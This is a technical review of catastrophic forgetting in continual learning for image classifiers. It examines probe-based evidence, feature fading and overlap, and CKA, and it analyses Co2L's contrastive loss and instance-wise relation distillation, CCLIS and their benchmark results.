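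In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) divided a dataset at random into four parts with the same classes in each, so that the data distribution did not change between stages. Their ensemble still did worse than joint training, in which one network kept training on all the data seen so far. Since the ensemble keeps every earlier version of the network, they attribute the difference to whether the network sees the data together.

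A small demonstration used handwritten digits. The first task was to tell odd from even on clean images, and the second was to tell small digits from large ones on noisy images. The test was to tell odd from even on noisy images. Joint training did better than the ensemble, which had been trained on both the odd–even distinction and noisy images, but never at the same time.

Hess and colleagues conclude that distillation can make up for forgetting but cannot provide this benefit, while replay restores some of it. If so, a distillation method without stored images should fall short of joint training even if it forgets nothing. But replay does not have this advantage in every set-up. In the 2023 table, it gained no more on the unseen task than fine-tuning did.

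### A 2026 study without the control

Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, argue that forgetting is mainly a failure of the last layer. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with no protection against forgetting, and then attached probes to each of its four blocks. The table shows accuracy on the first task.

| Accuracy on task 1 (%) | Right after task 1 | After task 10 |
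|---|---|---|
| Probe on block 1 | 64.5 | 66.7 |
| Probe on block 2 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| Probe on block 3 | 60.5 | 60.3 |
| Probe on block 4 (final features) | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| Network's own output | 54.8 | 0.0 |

They conclude from these numbers that the network retains 76% of what it learned about the first task but can no longer access it.

But the experiment includes neither a network that skipped the first task nor one with random weights, so the final 46.8% could come largely from features learned in tasks 2 to 10. The rise in blocks 1 and 2 supports this explanation. Later training cannot have restored knowledge of the first task, so it must have produced features that also suit that task's images.

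Machine unlearning tries to remove a class from a trained network on purpose. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of unlearning, reports that a probe on the original network classified 98.2% of the unwanted class correctly. A probe on a network retrained from scratch without that class still got 45.1%, although this network had never learned the class. The 45.1% figure doesn't transfer to a different set of classes, but it shows why a probe score in the forties needs a control.

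Trivedi and Melwani offer two further pieces of evidence. First, they freeze the final backbone and train a new last layer on the first task's images, which recovers 41.5% accuracy. This is another linear probe, so it does not add independent support. Second, they show that the saved copy from each task keeps its original accuracy. This is expected, because training a different copy of the network does not change the saved one.

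They also compared the main directions in which the features vary before and after training on the other nine tasks. The average angle between the two sets was 79 degrees, close to a right angle. They interpreted this as old knowledge being spread thinly across many dimensions, but it is equally consistent with the network having replaced most of its old features with new ones that happen to be useful.

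The network may also have had little to forget, since it reached only 54.8% on its first task, compared with 82% in the 2022 study of the same ten-way split.

### How features get lost or misread

Probes show how much a network can still separate, but they don't show what happened to the features. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe each feature, such as "yellow" or "curved", as a direction φ_i in the space of a layer's activations. The length of φ_i gives the strength of the feature. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, but then their directions overlap and each becomes harder to read. The allocated capacity of a feature measures how much of its direction it has to itself:

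C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

Two features, φ_1 = (1, 0) and φ_2 = (0, 1), are at right angles, so each has a capacity of 1. If training rotates φ_2 to (0.6, 0.8), the capacity of φ_1 falls to 1 / (1 + 0.36) = 0.74, although φ_1 has not moved. If φ_1 then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41. Masip and colleagues call the first kind of damage overlap and the second fading.

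A feature can also keep its full capacity and still be misread. If φ_1 were the only feature and rotated from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a classifier that reads the first coordinate would no longer detect it, but a new classifier would read it perfectly. A probe can recover features that the old classifier misreads but cannot recover lost capacity, so the gap between output and probe accuracy mostly reflects misreading.

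To see which features suffer, they analysed a simplified network in which training on a new task changes the feature directions themselves. The average update is

Δφ_i = −η · (Σ_j γ_j s_ij − β_i) · w

where w is the new task's weight vector, γ_j = w · φ_j is how strongly it uses feature j, s_ij is the average product of the activations of features i and j on the new images, and β_i is how well feature i predicts the new labels. η is the learning rate.

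If feature i never appears in the new images, s_ij and β_i are zero and the feature doesn't move, unless weight decay shrinks it. If the feature appears in the new images but doesn't help predict the new labels, β_i is zero but the first term is not. The update then moves the feature, and nothing in the loss keeps it readable. Grass in the background of both old and new photographs could be such a feature.

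In class-incremental training, the gradient that lowers the old logits also pushes active features away from the old classes' weight vectors. With cross-entropy, this push is strong only when the network gives an old class a noticeable probability on a new image.

Experiments with artificial data agreed with the analysis. When two tasks used the same features, forgetting on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.36 if the old features were useless for the new task, 0.33 if they had the opposite meaning and 0.21 if they had the same meaning. In the last case, a linear probe showed almost no forgetting. Training on the second task had made the features stronger, so the old classifier, which was fitted to weaker features, made errors.

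The evidence from a real network is more limited. Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each. They followed features from one task to the next with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes several saved versions of a model with one shared list of features. As the model trained on later tasks, the overlap among each task's five most important features changed little, but those features became weaker.

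They then built a classifier for each old task by hand from the current directions of its important features. This should have restored accuracy if misreading were the only problem, but it did so only for the first task and barely helped the others, which suggests that fading caused most of the accuracy loss. The test is not decisive, because a trained probe can use any direction in the features and might have recovered more than a classifier assembled from the crosscoder's list. When they repeated the experiment in the class-incremental setting, features faded less and overlap mattered more, so the relative importance of fading and overlap depends on the setting.

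In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) used a related tool to compare methods, including distillation. For each task they trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many patterns, with only a few active at once. They counted how many of a task's patterns seemed to vanish after later training, then counted again after fitting a linear map from the new features back to the old ones. The map is the same idea as the matrix in backward feature projection, but applied after training as a measurement.

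More patterns seemed to vanish with plain fine-tuning and EWC than with LwF and DER++. The linear map recovered many of them for every method, and nearly all for LwF on two tasks of Tiny-ImageNet. Distilling old outputs thus seems to let features drift in ways that a linear map can undo. However, the map was fitted on the old task's training images, so the results show what someone with those images could recover. The omitted test would show how much the same map could recover from a network that never saw the task.

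### Centred kernel alignment and what it misses

Some studies skip the classifier and compare the old and new features directly, usually with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Pass the same m images through both networks and collect the features in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per image. Subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent description is easier to picture. For each network, make a table of how similar every image is to every other, using dot products of their centred features. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and overall scale.

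Centered kernel alignment became popular partly because it identified corresponding layers in networks trained from different random initialisations, which several earlier measures had failed to do (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024).

CKA's main weakness is that it can give nearly the same score whether training shrinks a feature or deletes it. For example, four images might have two features, with values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If training shrinks the second feature to a tenth of its size, CKA between the old and new features is 0.714. If training deletes the second feature, CKA is 0.707. A linear classifier can still separate all four images after the feature shrinks, but it cannot tell the first image from the second after the feature is deleted.

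*Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling of features as one of several harmless changes that affect linear CKA. Duplicated and redundant features are others.

Davari and colleagues compared CKA with probe accuracy for a network that learned five classes of CIFAR-10 and then the other five. They took the CKA values from an earlier study by Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu and reproduced that study's set-up to measure probe accuracy.

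| First task, before and after the second | Probe before (%) | Probe after (%) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, next-to-last block | 80.1 | 79.0 | 0.31 |
| ResNet, last block | 85.8 | 80.1 | 0.22 |
| VGG, next-to-last block | 78.6 | 75.7 | 0.85 |
| VGG, last block | 81.5 | 75.5 | 0.66 |

The last blocks of the two networks each lost about six points of probe accuracy on the old task, though CKA was 0.22 in one and 0.66 in the other. The next-to-last ResNet block changed far more than its VGG counterpart by CKA, but lost less accuracy. In the first two ResNet blocks, probe accuracy rose by about one point. CKA was below 1 there too, because it falls with any change in the representation, including an improvement.

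CKA can also fail to detect a loss of accuracy. In artificial experiments by Masip and colleagues, it stayed high when two tasks used the same features in the same way, but output accuracy fell because the features had grown stronger.

*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes replacing CKA's ratio with a distance to make the measure better behaved. A distance would also measure only how far the features have moved, so it would not answer the objection about direction. CKA is useful for checking whether a penalty such as LUCIR's keeps features still, which is how Gu and colleagues used it, but it is a poor measure of forgetting.

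### Probes with all the old data and classifiers with a small buffer

A linear probe uses every training image of the old task. A system partway through a class-incremental sequence doesn't have those images, so probe accuracy can be far above what that system could reach. This literature uses at least four classifiers, which measure different things.

| Classifier on top of the features | Images used to fit it | What its accuracy measures |
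|---|---|---|
| The network's own last layer | Whatever training supplied | How well the system works as it stands |
| Probe for one task | All images of that task | Whether the features still separate that task's classes from each other |
| Probe for all classes | All images of every task | Whether the features also separate old classes from new ones |
| New layer or class means from a buffer | A few stored images per class | What a system with that much memory could recover |

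In the 2022 study, after SupCon fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, probes fitted on all the data averaged 74.0% accuracy over the ten tasks. Assigning each image to the nearest class mean, computed from five stored images per class, averaged 53.9%. Some of the 20-point gap may come from using class means instead of a trained linear layer, but the lack of data must account for much of it. The class-mean result was still close to the 54.8% from replay with five images per class, and it used the stored images only after training.

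Lanzillotta and colleagues measured two kinds of forgetting with replay buffers of different sizes. They call the loss at the network's output shallow forgetting, and the loss under a linear probe trained on all the data deep forgetting. Even a small buffer largely prevented deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting shrank slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between them closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. Distillation did not remove the gap, which also appeared with iCaRL, DER and FDR.

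The table comes from one of their variants, which split CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes, kept 5% of the old images, and used a narrow layer to limit the network to ten features.

| Points lost | Network's own output | Full-data probe |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

In the class-incremental case, about half of the loss remained even with a probe fitted on all the data. The damage is probably larger than usual because there are so few features, but the result is still a reason not to treat the mild task-incremental losses as typical.

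They attribute the gap to the network's repeated training on its stored images, which pulls those images' features tightly around the class averages. The smaller the buffer, the tighter the features cluster. Other images of the same classes, which the network no longer trains on, stay spread out in directions where the stored ones hardly vary. Many different classifiers therefore fit the stored images perfectly, but most of them put the boundary in the wrong place for the other images. The averages of the stored images also lie too far from the centre of the feature space.

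A classifier built directly from class means and a shared covariance estimate worked well on Tiny-ImageNet when both were computed from the full data. Accuracy fell when the means came from the replay buffer instead. When the covariance also came from the buffer, the classifier did worse than the network's own last layer.

Better use of the buffer might recover accuracy that would otherwise require a larger one. iCaRL's herding is a partial example, since the images it stores have nearly the same class means as the full data. Some later methods, including Co2L, train the representation first and then fit a classifier on stored and current images. Their reported accuracy therefore depends on the buffer both for preserving features and for training the classifier.

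## Co2L and the distillation of similarities between examples

Co2L trains only the backbone during a task and fits a classifier afterwards. As the apples and bananas example showed, a network can lose a feature such as colour when a later task does not need it. Features that many tasks need should last longer, because later training keeps using them. Cha, Lee and Shin (2021) argue in *Co2L* that contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing images, produces more of these features than training with a classifier does.

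### Contrastive training without protection

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes, with no replay and no distillation. They trained one ResNet-18's backbone and classifier together in the usual way, and trained only the backbone of the other with a contrastive loss. After each task, they froze both backbones and fitted new linear classifiers to all the training images seen so far. In a second test, they fitted the classifiers to images of all ten classes, including those the backbones had not yet been trained on.

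| Mean accuracy with a new classifier (%) | Backbone and classifier together | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| On earlier tasks | 21.8 | 66.5 |
| On tasks not yet seen | 32.8 | 62.8 |

The classifiers had to choose among all the classes, a harder test than the task-by-task probes of Davari and colleagues. Even so, 21.8% is surprisingly low. Random guessing would average about 14% over the same stages, so the ordinary network's features were of little use for old classes. But in Davari and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning came within about three points of contrastive fine-tuning.

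Part of the gap may come from data augmentation, the random changes made to each image during training. Co2L crops and flips the images, changes their colours with a probability of 80% and turns them grey with a probability of 20%. A network trained on some grey bananas cannot rely on yellow alone to recognise them, whichever loss it uses. Cha and colleagues do not report which augmentations they used for the ordinary network or how many epochs they trained it for.

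Hess and colleagues did control for augmentation. They used the same augmentations for contrastive and ordinary training, and took the contrastive schedule from Co2L. Their contrastive network scored lower on linear probes than their ordinary one. The probes separated classes only within a task, so the result does not directly contradict the CIFAR-10 figures, but it suggests that contrastive losses have an advantage only in some set-ups.

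Contrastive training may also reduce plasticity. Davari and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers. Contrastive fine-tuning retained more of ImageNet than LwF did, as measured by a probe. It matched ordinary fine-tuning on scenes but did worse on birds (50.4% versus 54.5%) and flowers (85.3% versus 89.3%).

### The supervised contrastive loss

Co2L builds on the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. Each training step takes a batch of N images and makes two random augmentations of each, giving 2N views. The backbone and a projection head turn every view into an embedding z of length one, so the dot product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them.

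Each view takes a turn as the anchor. Its positives, P(i), are all the other views with the same label, including the second view of the same image. The remaining views are its negatives. The loss is

SupCon = Σ_i −(1 / |P(i)|) Σ_{p in P(i)} log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_{a ≠ i} exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

where τ is a temperature. The expression in square brackets is a softmax over the other views in the batch, where an ordinary classifier would have a softmax over classes.

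Suppose the anchor is a cat whose similarity is 0.8 to another cat, 0.2 to a dog and −0.5 to a truck. At τ = 0.5, the other cat gets a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.32. If the dog's similarity rises to 0.6, the probability falls to 0.57 and the loss rises to 0.56. Training can lower the loss by pulling the two cats together or by pushing the dog away.

When an anchor has several positives, the sum over them could also go inside the logarithm, but Khosla and colleagues measured only 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet with that version, compared with 78.7% with the sum outside. The difference comes from how strongly each positive pulls on the anchor. For example, if a cat has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two other cats and τ = 0.1, both get a target weight of 0.5 in the gradient when the sum is outside. When it is inside, the weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003, so the distant cat has almost no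 effect even though it is the one that most needs to move closer.

After this training, Khosla and colleagues discard the projection head, freeze the backbone and fit a linear classifier to its features with cross-entropy. With a 200-layer ResNet, the method reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.8 percentage points above the best earlier result for that architecture.

Training the backbone separately from the classifier is attractive for incremental learning because there is no classifier while the backbone trains, so the loss cannot push down the weights of old classes. However, contrastive losses work best with many varied negatives, which are scarce in incremental learning. In the first CIFAR-10 task, for example, the only negatives for a photograph of an aeroplane are photographs of cars.

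### Stored images as negatives only

A replay buffer supplies only a few additional negatives. Cha and colleagues sample training images uniformly from the current task and the buffer combined. The last CIFAR-10 task has 10,000 new images, and the smaller of their two buffers holds 200 stored ones. A batch of 512 images then contains about ten stored images, or roughly one for each of the eight old classes.

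In the original SupCon, each stored image would also serve as an anchor. Training would repeatedly pull the same 25 cat photographs towards each other. The other 4,975 cats are gone, and their features need not follow. Cha and colleagues therefore sum the loss only over anchors from the current task:

asymmetric SupCon = the same expression, with i running over current images only

The classes of different tasks do not overlap, so a stored image is never a positive for a current anchor. A stored image of a cat, for example, appears only in the denominator, where it pushes current images of ships and trucks away. This loss does not pull the cat towards other cats or keep it apart from stored dogs, so those relations depend on the distillation term.

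### Instance-wise relation distillation

Instance-wise relation distillation (IRD) preserves how similar each view in a batch is to every other view. It takes the following steps:

1. Pass all 2N views, from both current and stored images, through the network saved after the previous task and through the current network.
2. For each view i, compute the similarity z_i · z_j to every other view j in each network.
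3. Turn each list of similarities into probabilities with a softmax.
4. Take the cross-entropy between the saved network's probabilities and the current network's, and add it up over all views.

In symbols,

p_ij = exp(z_i · z_j / κ) / Σ_{k ≠ i} exp(z_i · z_k / κ)

IRD = −Σ_i Σ_{j ≠ i} p_ij(saved) · log p_ij(current)

Co2L's total loss is asymmetric SupCon plus λ times IRD, with λ = 1 in all of its experiments. The saved network stays fixed during each task, and the first task has no IRD term.

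Suppose an anchor cat had a similarity of 0.9 to a second cat and 0.1 to a dog in the saved network, and training has moved both similarities to 0.5. With κ = 0.2 for both networks, the saved probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02 and the current ones are 0.5 and 0.5. The loss is

−0.98 · ln 0.5 − 0.02 · ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69

With the original similarities, the loss would be 0.09, its minimum. The gradient on each similarity is (p_current − p_saved) / κ, which is about −2.4 for the second cat and +2.4 for the dog. Gradient descent therefore moves the anchor back towards the second cat and away from the dog.

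IRD ignores where the embeddings are, as long as they keep the same arrangement. Two embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. If training rotates the whole space by 90 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the similarity is still 0.6. For any rotation R,

(R z_i) · (R z_j) = z_i · z_j

so IRD does not change. LUCIR's penalty on the direction of the features would be at 1 for each image after the same rotation. The freedom does no harm in Co2L, because it fits a new classifier after every task. In a network that kept its old classifier, a rotation could ruin the predictions.

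There is a second possible freedom, similar to the one in LwF, because adding a constant to all of an anchor's similarities leaves its softmax unchanged. In practice, the embeddings cannot shift this way. Each similarity belongs to two anchors, so the constant would have to be the same for every pair in the batch, and a thousand views in 128 dimensions cannot be arranged to allow that.

IRD can also interfere with learning. A network that has never seen ships or trucks may place a ship closer to a truck than to another ship. SupCon then pulls the two ships together, while IRD penalizes moving the first ship away from the truck. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Neural Collapse Contrastive* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) argues that SupCon increasingly outweighs IRD as training on a task continues.

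### Different temperatures for the saved and current networks

The example above used one temperature for both networks, but Co2L allows two, κ* for the saved network and κ for the current one. Cha and colleagues searched over a few values on held-out training images and chose κ* = 0.01 and κ = 0.2 for CIFAR-10, and 0.1 for both temperatures for Tiny-ImageNet.

When the two temperatures differ, leaving the representation unchanged does not minimise the loss. Suppose the saved network's similarities are 0.6 to one image and 0.5 to another. At κ* = 0.01, these become probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.00005. If the current network has the same similarities, its probabilities at κ = 0.2 are only 0.62 and 0.38. The loss is then about 0.47, whereas its minimum is close to zero.

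The two softmax outputs match when

current gap = (κ / κ*) · saved gap

which here means a gap 20 times as wide. A saved gap of 0.1 calls for a current gap of 2, which requires similarities of 1 and −1. No embedding can match a saved gap wider than 0.1, because cosines have no larger range. On CIFAR-10, then, IRD does more than hold the old similarities in place. It pulls each view towards its nearest neighbour in the saved network and pushes the others away.

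Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021) used the same two values in *SEED*, the method that inspired IRD. They trained a small network to match the similarity scores of a large one that had learned without labels, with a temperature of 0.01 for the large network and 0.2 for the small one. They point out that as the teacher's temperature approaches zero, its probabilities concentrate on a single item and the loss becomes a contrastive loss with one positive. In SEED that positive is the teacher's own embedding of the same image. IRD leaves the anchor out of the comparison, so its positive is whichever other view was closest to the anchor in the saved network. This will often be the second view of the same image or another image of the same class.

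If so, IRD partly makes up for what stored images lose under asymmetric SupCon. A stored image of a cat is never an anchor in the contrastive loss, but it is one in IRD, which pulls it towards a view that the saved network found similar. Cha and colleagues do not discuss this, though it fits their ablations well.

### Training in two stages

The first stage trains the backbone and the projection head. It lasts 500 epochs for the first task on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and for each later task it lasts 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on Tiny-ImageNet. After each task, Co2L updates the buffer with the same number of randomly chosen images for every class.

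The second stage freezes the backbone, drops the projection head and trains a linear classifier for 100 epochs on the images of the latest task and the buffer. To counter the class imbalance, it picks a class at random and then an image from that class. After the last CIFAR-10 task, the classifier therefore trains on each old image at least 200 times as often as on each new one.

Balanced sampling removes the bias towards new classes but cannot replace the missing images. DER and plain replay fit the classifier weights for cats to all 5,000 cat images during the task that includes cats, and later training is meant to preserve those weights. Co2L instead fits its final weights for cats to at most 25 cat images.

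### What IRD contributes

Cha and colleagues removed the buffer and IRD in turn on split CIFAR-10. Every version used 200 stored images to fit the final classifier, so "no replay" means only that the backbone was not trained on these images.

| Accuracy after five tasks (%) | Without IRD | With IRD |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 53.25 ± 1.70 | 58.89 ± 2.61 |
| 200 images replayed | 53.57 ± 1.03 | 65.57 ± 1.37 |

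IRD adds 5.6 points without replay and 12.0 with it. Replay adds almost nothing without IRD and 6.7 points with it. Ten stored images in a batch of 512 are apparently too few to help only as negatives, but they help when IRD preserves their relations to the other images.

An independent rerun supports the value of IRD. Lanza and colleagues trained the same backbone using asymmetric SupCon, with and without IRD, on sequences of two, three and five tasks. They stored 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 800 for CIFAR-100.

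| Accuracy (%), without IRD → with IRD | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.88 → 84.27 | 62.95 → 77.22 | 47.58 → 70.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.65 → 56.37 | 43.38 → 48.96 | 36.19 → 42.66 |

IRD helped in all six cases, and the gain grew with the number of tasks, from 8 to 23 points on CIFAR-10 and from 5 to 6 on CIFAR-100. Joint SupCon training on all the classes reached 94.98% on CIFAR-10 and 70.24% on CIFAR-100, far above what the network reached with IRD after five tasks. The five-task CIFAR-10 figures differ from the original ones by five to six points in opposite directions, so the size of the gain is less certain than the fact that IRD helps.

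Replay helped much less on datasets with more classes. Dang and colleagues ran Co2L with IRD, with and without replaying stored images to the backbone. Replaying 200 images raised accuracy only from 26.89% to 27.38% on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes, and from 13.43% to 13.88% on Tiny-ImageNet. A buffer of 200 holds two images per class for CIFAR-100 and one for Tiny-ImageNet.

### Relations compared with positions

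Cha and colleagues also tried three alternatives to IRD for preserving the contrastive representation, all with the same asymmetric SupCon loss. The first compares similarities as SEED does, using the backbone's features instead of the embeddings. The other two penalise the squared distance between old and new vectors, one for the features and the other for the projection head's outputs before scaling.

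| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, 200 stored | CIFAR-10, 500 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 500 stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities between features (SEED) | 53.42 | 61.65 | 12.04 |
| Squared distance, features | 56.31 | 62.83 | 14.89 |
| Squared distance, projection outputs | 53.10 | 57.47 | 14.73 |
| Similarities between embeddings (IRD) | 65.57 | 74.26 | 20.12 |

IRD performs better by a wide margin. Cha and colleagues suggest that distillation works best when it acts in the same space as the contrastive loss, where training changes the similarity between embeddings.

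But the alternatives look suspiciously weak. With 200 stored images, SEED and the squared distance between projection outputs did no better than no distillation (53.57%), whereas Gu and colleagues found that matching features directly added three points to DER++ on the same benchmark. The Co2L paper reports no search over the weights of the alternative penalties, and a squared distance and a cross-entropy with the same weight can affect training to very different degrees. The comparison supports IRD as a good choice for this loss but does not establish that preserving relations is generally better than preserving positions.

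### What the asymmetry contributes

Cha and colleagues also compared asymmetric SupCon with the original, keeping IRD in both.

| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, 200 stored | CIFAR-10, 500 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 200 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 500 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SupCon | 60.49 ± 0.72 | 68.66 ± 0.68 | 13.51 ± 0.48 | 19.68 ± 0.62 |
| Asymmetric SupCon | 65.57 ± 1.37 | 74.26 ± 0.77 | 13.88 ± 0.40 | 20.12 ± 0.42 |

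The asymmetry improves accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than five points. Plots of the features show why. With the original loss, the stored images of a class sit close together, while the rest of the class spreads out around them. With the asymmetric loss, the stored images spread over the same region as the rest, so a classifier fitted to them represents the whole class better. Lanzillotta and colleagues found the same clustering of stored images with replay in general.

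On Tiny-ImageNet the gain is under half a point, which is within the variation between runs. A buffer of 200 images holds one per class, so a stored anchor's only positive is its own second view, and the original loss has no cluster of stored images to tighten.

If the asymmetric loss helps by reducing overfitting to a small buffer, it should stop helping when the buffer is unlimited. Cha and colleagues tested this by keeping every old CIFAR-10 image. Without IRD, the asymmetric loss did worse than the original because it discarded useful positives for no benefit. The gap closed as they increased the weight of IRD. They took this to suggest that IRD makes up for the missing positives, as one would expect if a low teacher temperature turns the nearest old neighbour into a positive.

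### How much better than replay

The main comparison sets Co2L against nine replay methods. The table gives the two strongest of them, with the spread over ten runs.

| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, 200 stored | CIFAR-10, 500 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 200 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 500 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 61.93 ± 1.79 | 70.51 ± 1.67 | 11.87 ± 0.78 | 17.75 ± 1.14 |
| DER++ | 64.88 ± 1.17 | 72.70 ± 1.36 | 10.96 ± 1.17 | 19.38 ± 1.41 |
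| Co2L | 65.57 ± 1.37 | 74.26 ± 0.77 | 13.88 ± 0.40 | 20.12 ± 0.42 |

Co2L is ahead in every column, but with 200 stored images on CIFAR-10 it leads DER++ by only 0.7 points, less than the spread of either method. Its 1.6-point lead with 500 images is more convincing, as is its two-point lead over DER on Tiny-ImageNet with 200 images. However, Boschini's later rerun of iCaRL reached 14.7% in that Tiny-ImageNet setting, above Co2L.

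The methods were also trained for different lengths of time. Cha and colleagues copied the CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet baselines from Buzzega and colleagues, who trained for 50 epochs per CIFAR-10 task and 100 per Tiny-ImageNet task.

| Total epochs over all tasks | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DER, DER++ and other baselines | 250 | 1,000 |
| Co2L, backbone only | 900 | 950 |

Co2L and the baselines trained for nearly the same number of epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 Co2L trained for 3.6 times as many. Each of its epochs also passed two views of every image through both the current and the saved network. The baselines used only crops and flips, while Co2L changed colours as well. Longer training might not have helped the baselines, since each extra pass over the new images can overwrite more old features. But Buzzega and colleagues had fixed the batch sizes so that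 all methods would make the same number of updates, and the comparison with Co2L lacks that control. A lead of one or two points on CIFAR-10 is too small to credit to the loss function alone.

The largest challenge to Co2L comes from tests on CIFAR-100, which Cha and colleagues did not use. Dang and colleagues split the dataset into five tasks of 20 classes and compared Co2L with earlier methods.

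| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | Class-incremental, 200 stored | Class-incremental, 500 stored | Task-incremental, 200 stored | Task-incremental, 500 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 21.78 | 27.66 | 60.19 | 66.23 |
| iCaRL | 28.00 | 33.25 | 51.43 | 58.16 |
| DER | 31.23 | 41.36 | 63.09 | 71.73 |
| Co2L | 27.38 | 37.02 | 53.94 | 62.44 |

Co2L trails DER by about four points in class-incremental learning and by nine in task-incremental learning, where even plain replay beats it. The task-incremental result suggests a cause. When the network is given the task, the bias towards new classes hardly matters, so Co2L's balanced classifier loses its advantage. That classifier is fitted to only two or three images per old class, while the classifiers it is compared with once trained on all 500. Dang and colleagues similarly attribute their own method's small gains on datasets with many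 classes to the classifier and not the representation.

Dang and colleagues were proposing a competing method, and the settings they list for Co2L on CIFAR-100 are the ones Cha and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Their results still look plausible, because Lanza and colleagues got 42.66% on the same five-task split with 800 stored images, in line with Dang and colleagues' 27.38% with 200 and 37.02% with 500.

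The forgetting figures in the same study complicate the claim that Co2L forgets less. With 200 stored images, average forgetting, the drop from peak accuracy, was 36.4 points for Co2L and 35.8 for DER on CIFAR-10, 67.8 and 62.7 on CIFAR-100, and 73.3 and 64.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. Co2L was still more accurate than DER on two of these datasets. Its lead on Tiny-ImageNet must therefore come from learning each task better initially, perhaps helped by the long first task and the stronger augmentation.

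## CCLIS, CILA and changes to Co2L's distillation term

IRD compares each view with the other views in the batch. Late in a sequence of tasks, most of these are images of new classes, on which the saved network never trained. Co2L also gives IRD the same weight in every task and applies it to every dimension of the embedding. Later methods changed each of these choices.

### Comparing images with learned prototypes

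Li, Azizov and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Continual Learning with Importance Sampling and Prototype-Instance Relation Distillation*, compare each image with one vector per class, its prototype. Their method, CCLIS, doesn't compute prototypes as class averages. They start at random values and train by gradient descent along with the network. Let c_i be the prototype of class i, z_j the embedding of image j and s_ij = c_i · z_j / τ. The contrastive loss for an image j of class i is

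−log [ exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik) ]

where the sum runs over images. The softmax in an ordinary classifier compares all the classes for one image, but this one compares all the images for one class. Stored images count as positives, so training also pulls a stored cat towards the cat prototype, which Co2L's asymmetric loss does not do. One view per image is enough, because each image always has its prototype as a partner.

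The distillation term, prototype-instance relation distillation (PRD), turns an image's similarities to all the prototypes into probabilities and compares them between the saved and current networks:

q_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_lj), with l running over classes

PRD = −Σ_j Σ_i q_ij(saved) · log q_ij(current)

PRD uses a temperature of 0.1 for the saved network and 0.2 for the current one. Like IRD on CIFAR-10, it therefore widens the gaps between the old similarities instead of only preserving them.

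If the prototypes are treated as class weights, PRD is LwF's distillation of old outputs, applied to the embeddings with the help of stored images. It always compares a stored cat image with the old classes, whatever else the batch contains. But as published, the sum over classes also includes those of the current task, whose prototypes are untrained in the saved network. Zhu's masking was meant to remove such targets.

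### Choosing which images to store

The denominator of the contrastive loss should include every old image, but most of them are gone. Importance sampling estimates a sum from a few of its terms by drawing some terms more often than others and dividing each drawn term by its probability. If image k of class m entered the buffer with probability g_k, and the buffer holds n_m images of that class, the image contributes

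exp(s_ik) / (g_k · n_m)

to the denominator for the prototype of another class i.

Suppose four cat photographs would contribute 1, 2, 3 and 10 to the ship prototype's denominator, a total of 16, and there is room to store one. The total is estimated by dividing the stored photograph's contribution by its probability of being chosen. If each photograph has a probability of 1/4, the estimate is 4, 8, 12 or 40. If the probabilities are 1/16, 2/16, 3/16 and 10/16, the estimate is always 16.

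The ideal probabilities differ from one prototype to the next, but the buffer has to serve them all. Li and colleagues choose the distribution with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal ones, which is their mean:

g_k ∝ Σ_{i ≠ m} p_i(k),  p_i(k) = exp(s_ik) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

Here l indexes the images available at the end of the task. A cat that resembles a dog is therefore more likely to enter the buffer than a typical cat, whereas iCaRL's herding favors typical images. In plots of the features, the stored images lie mostly at the edges of the class clusters, while Co2L's random selection spreads them evenly.

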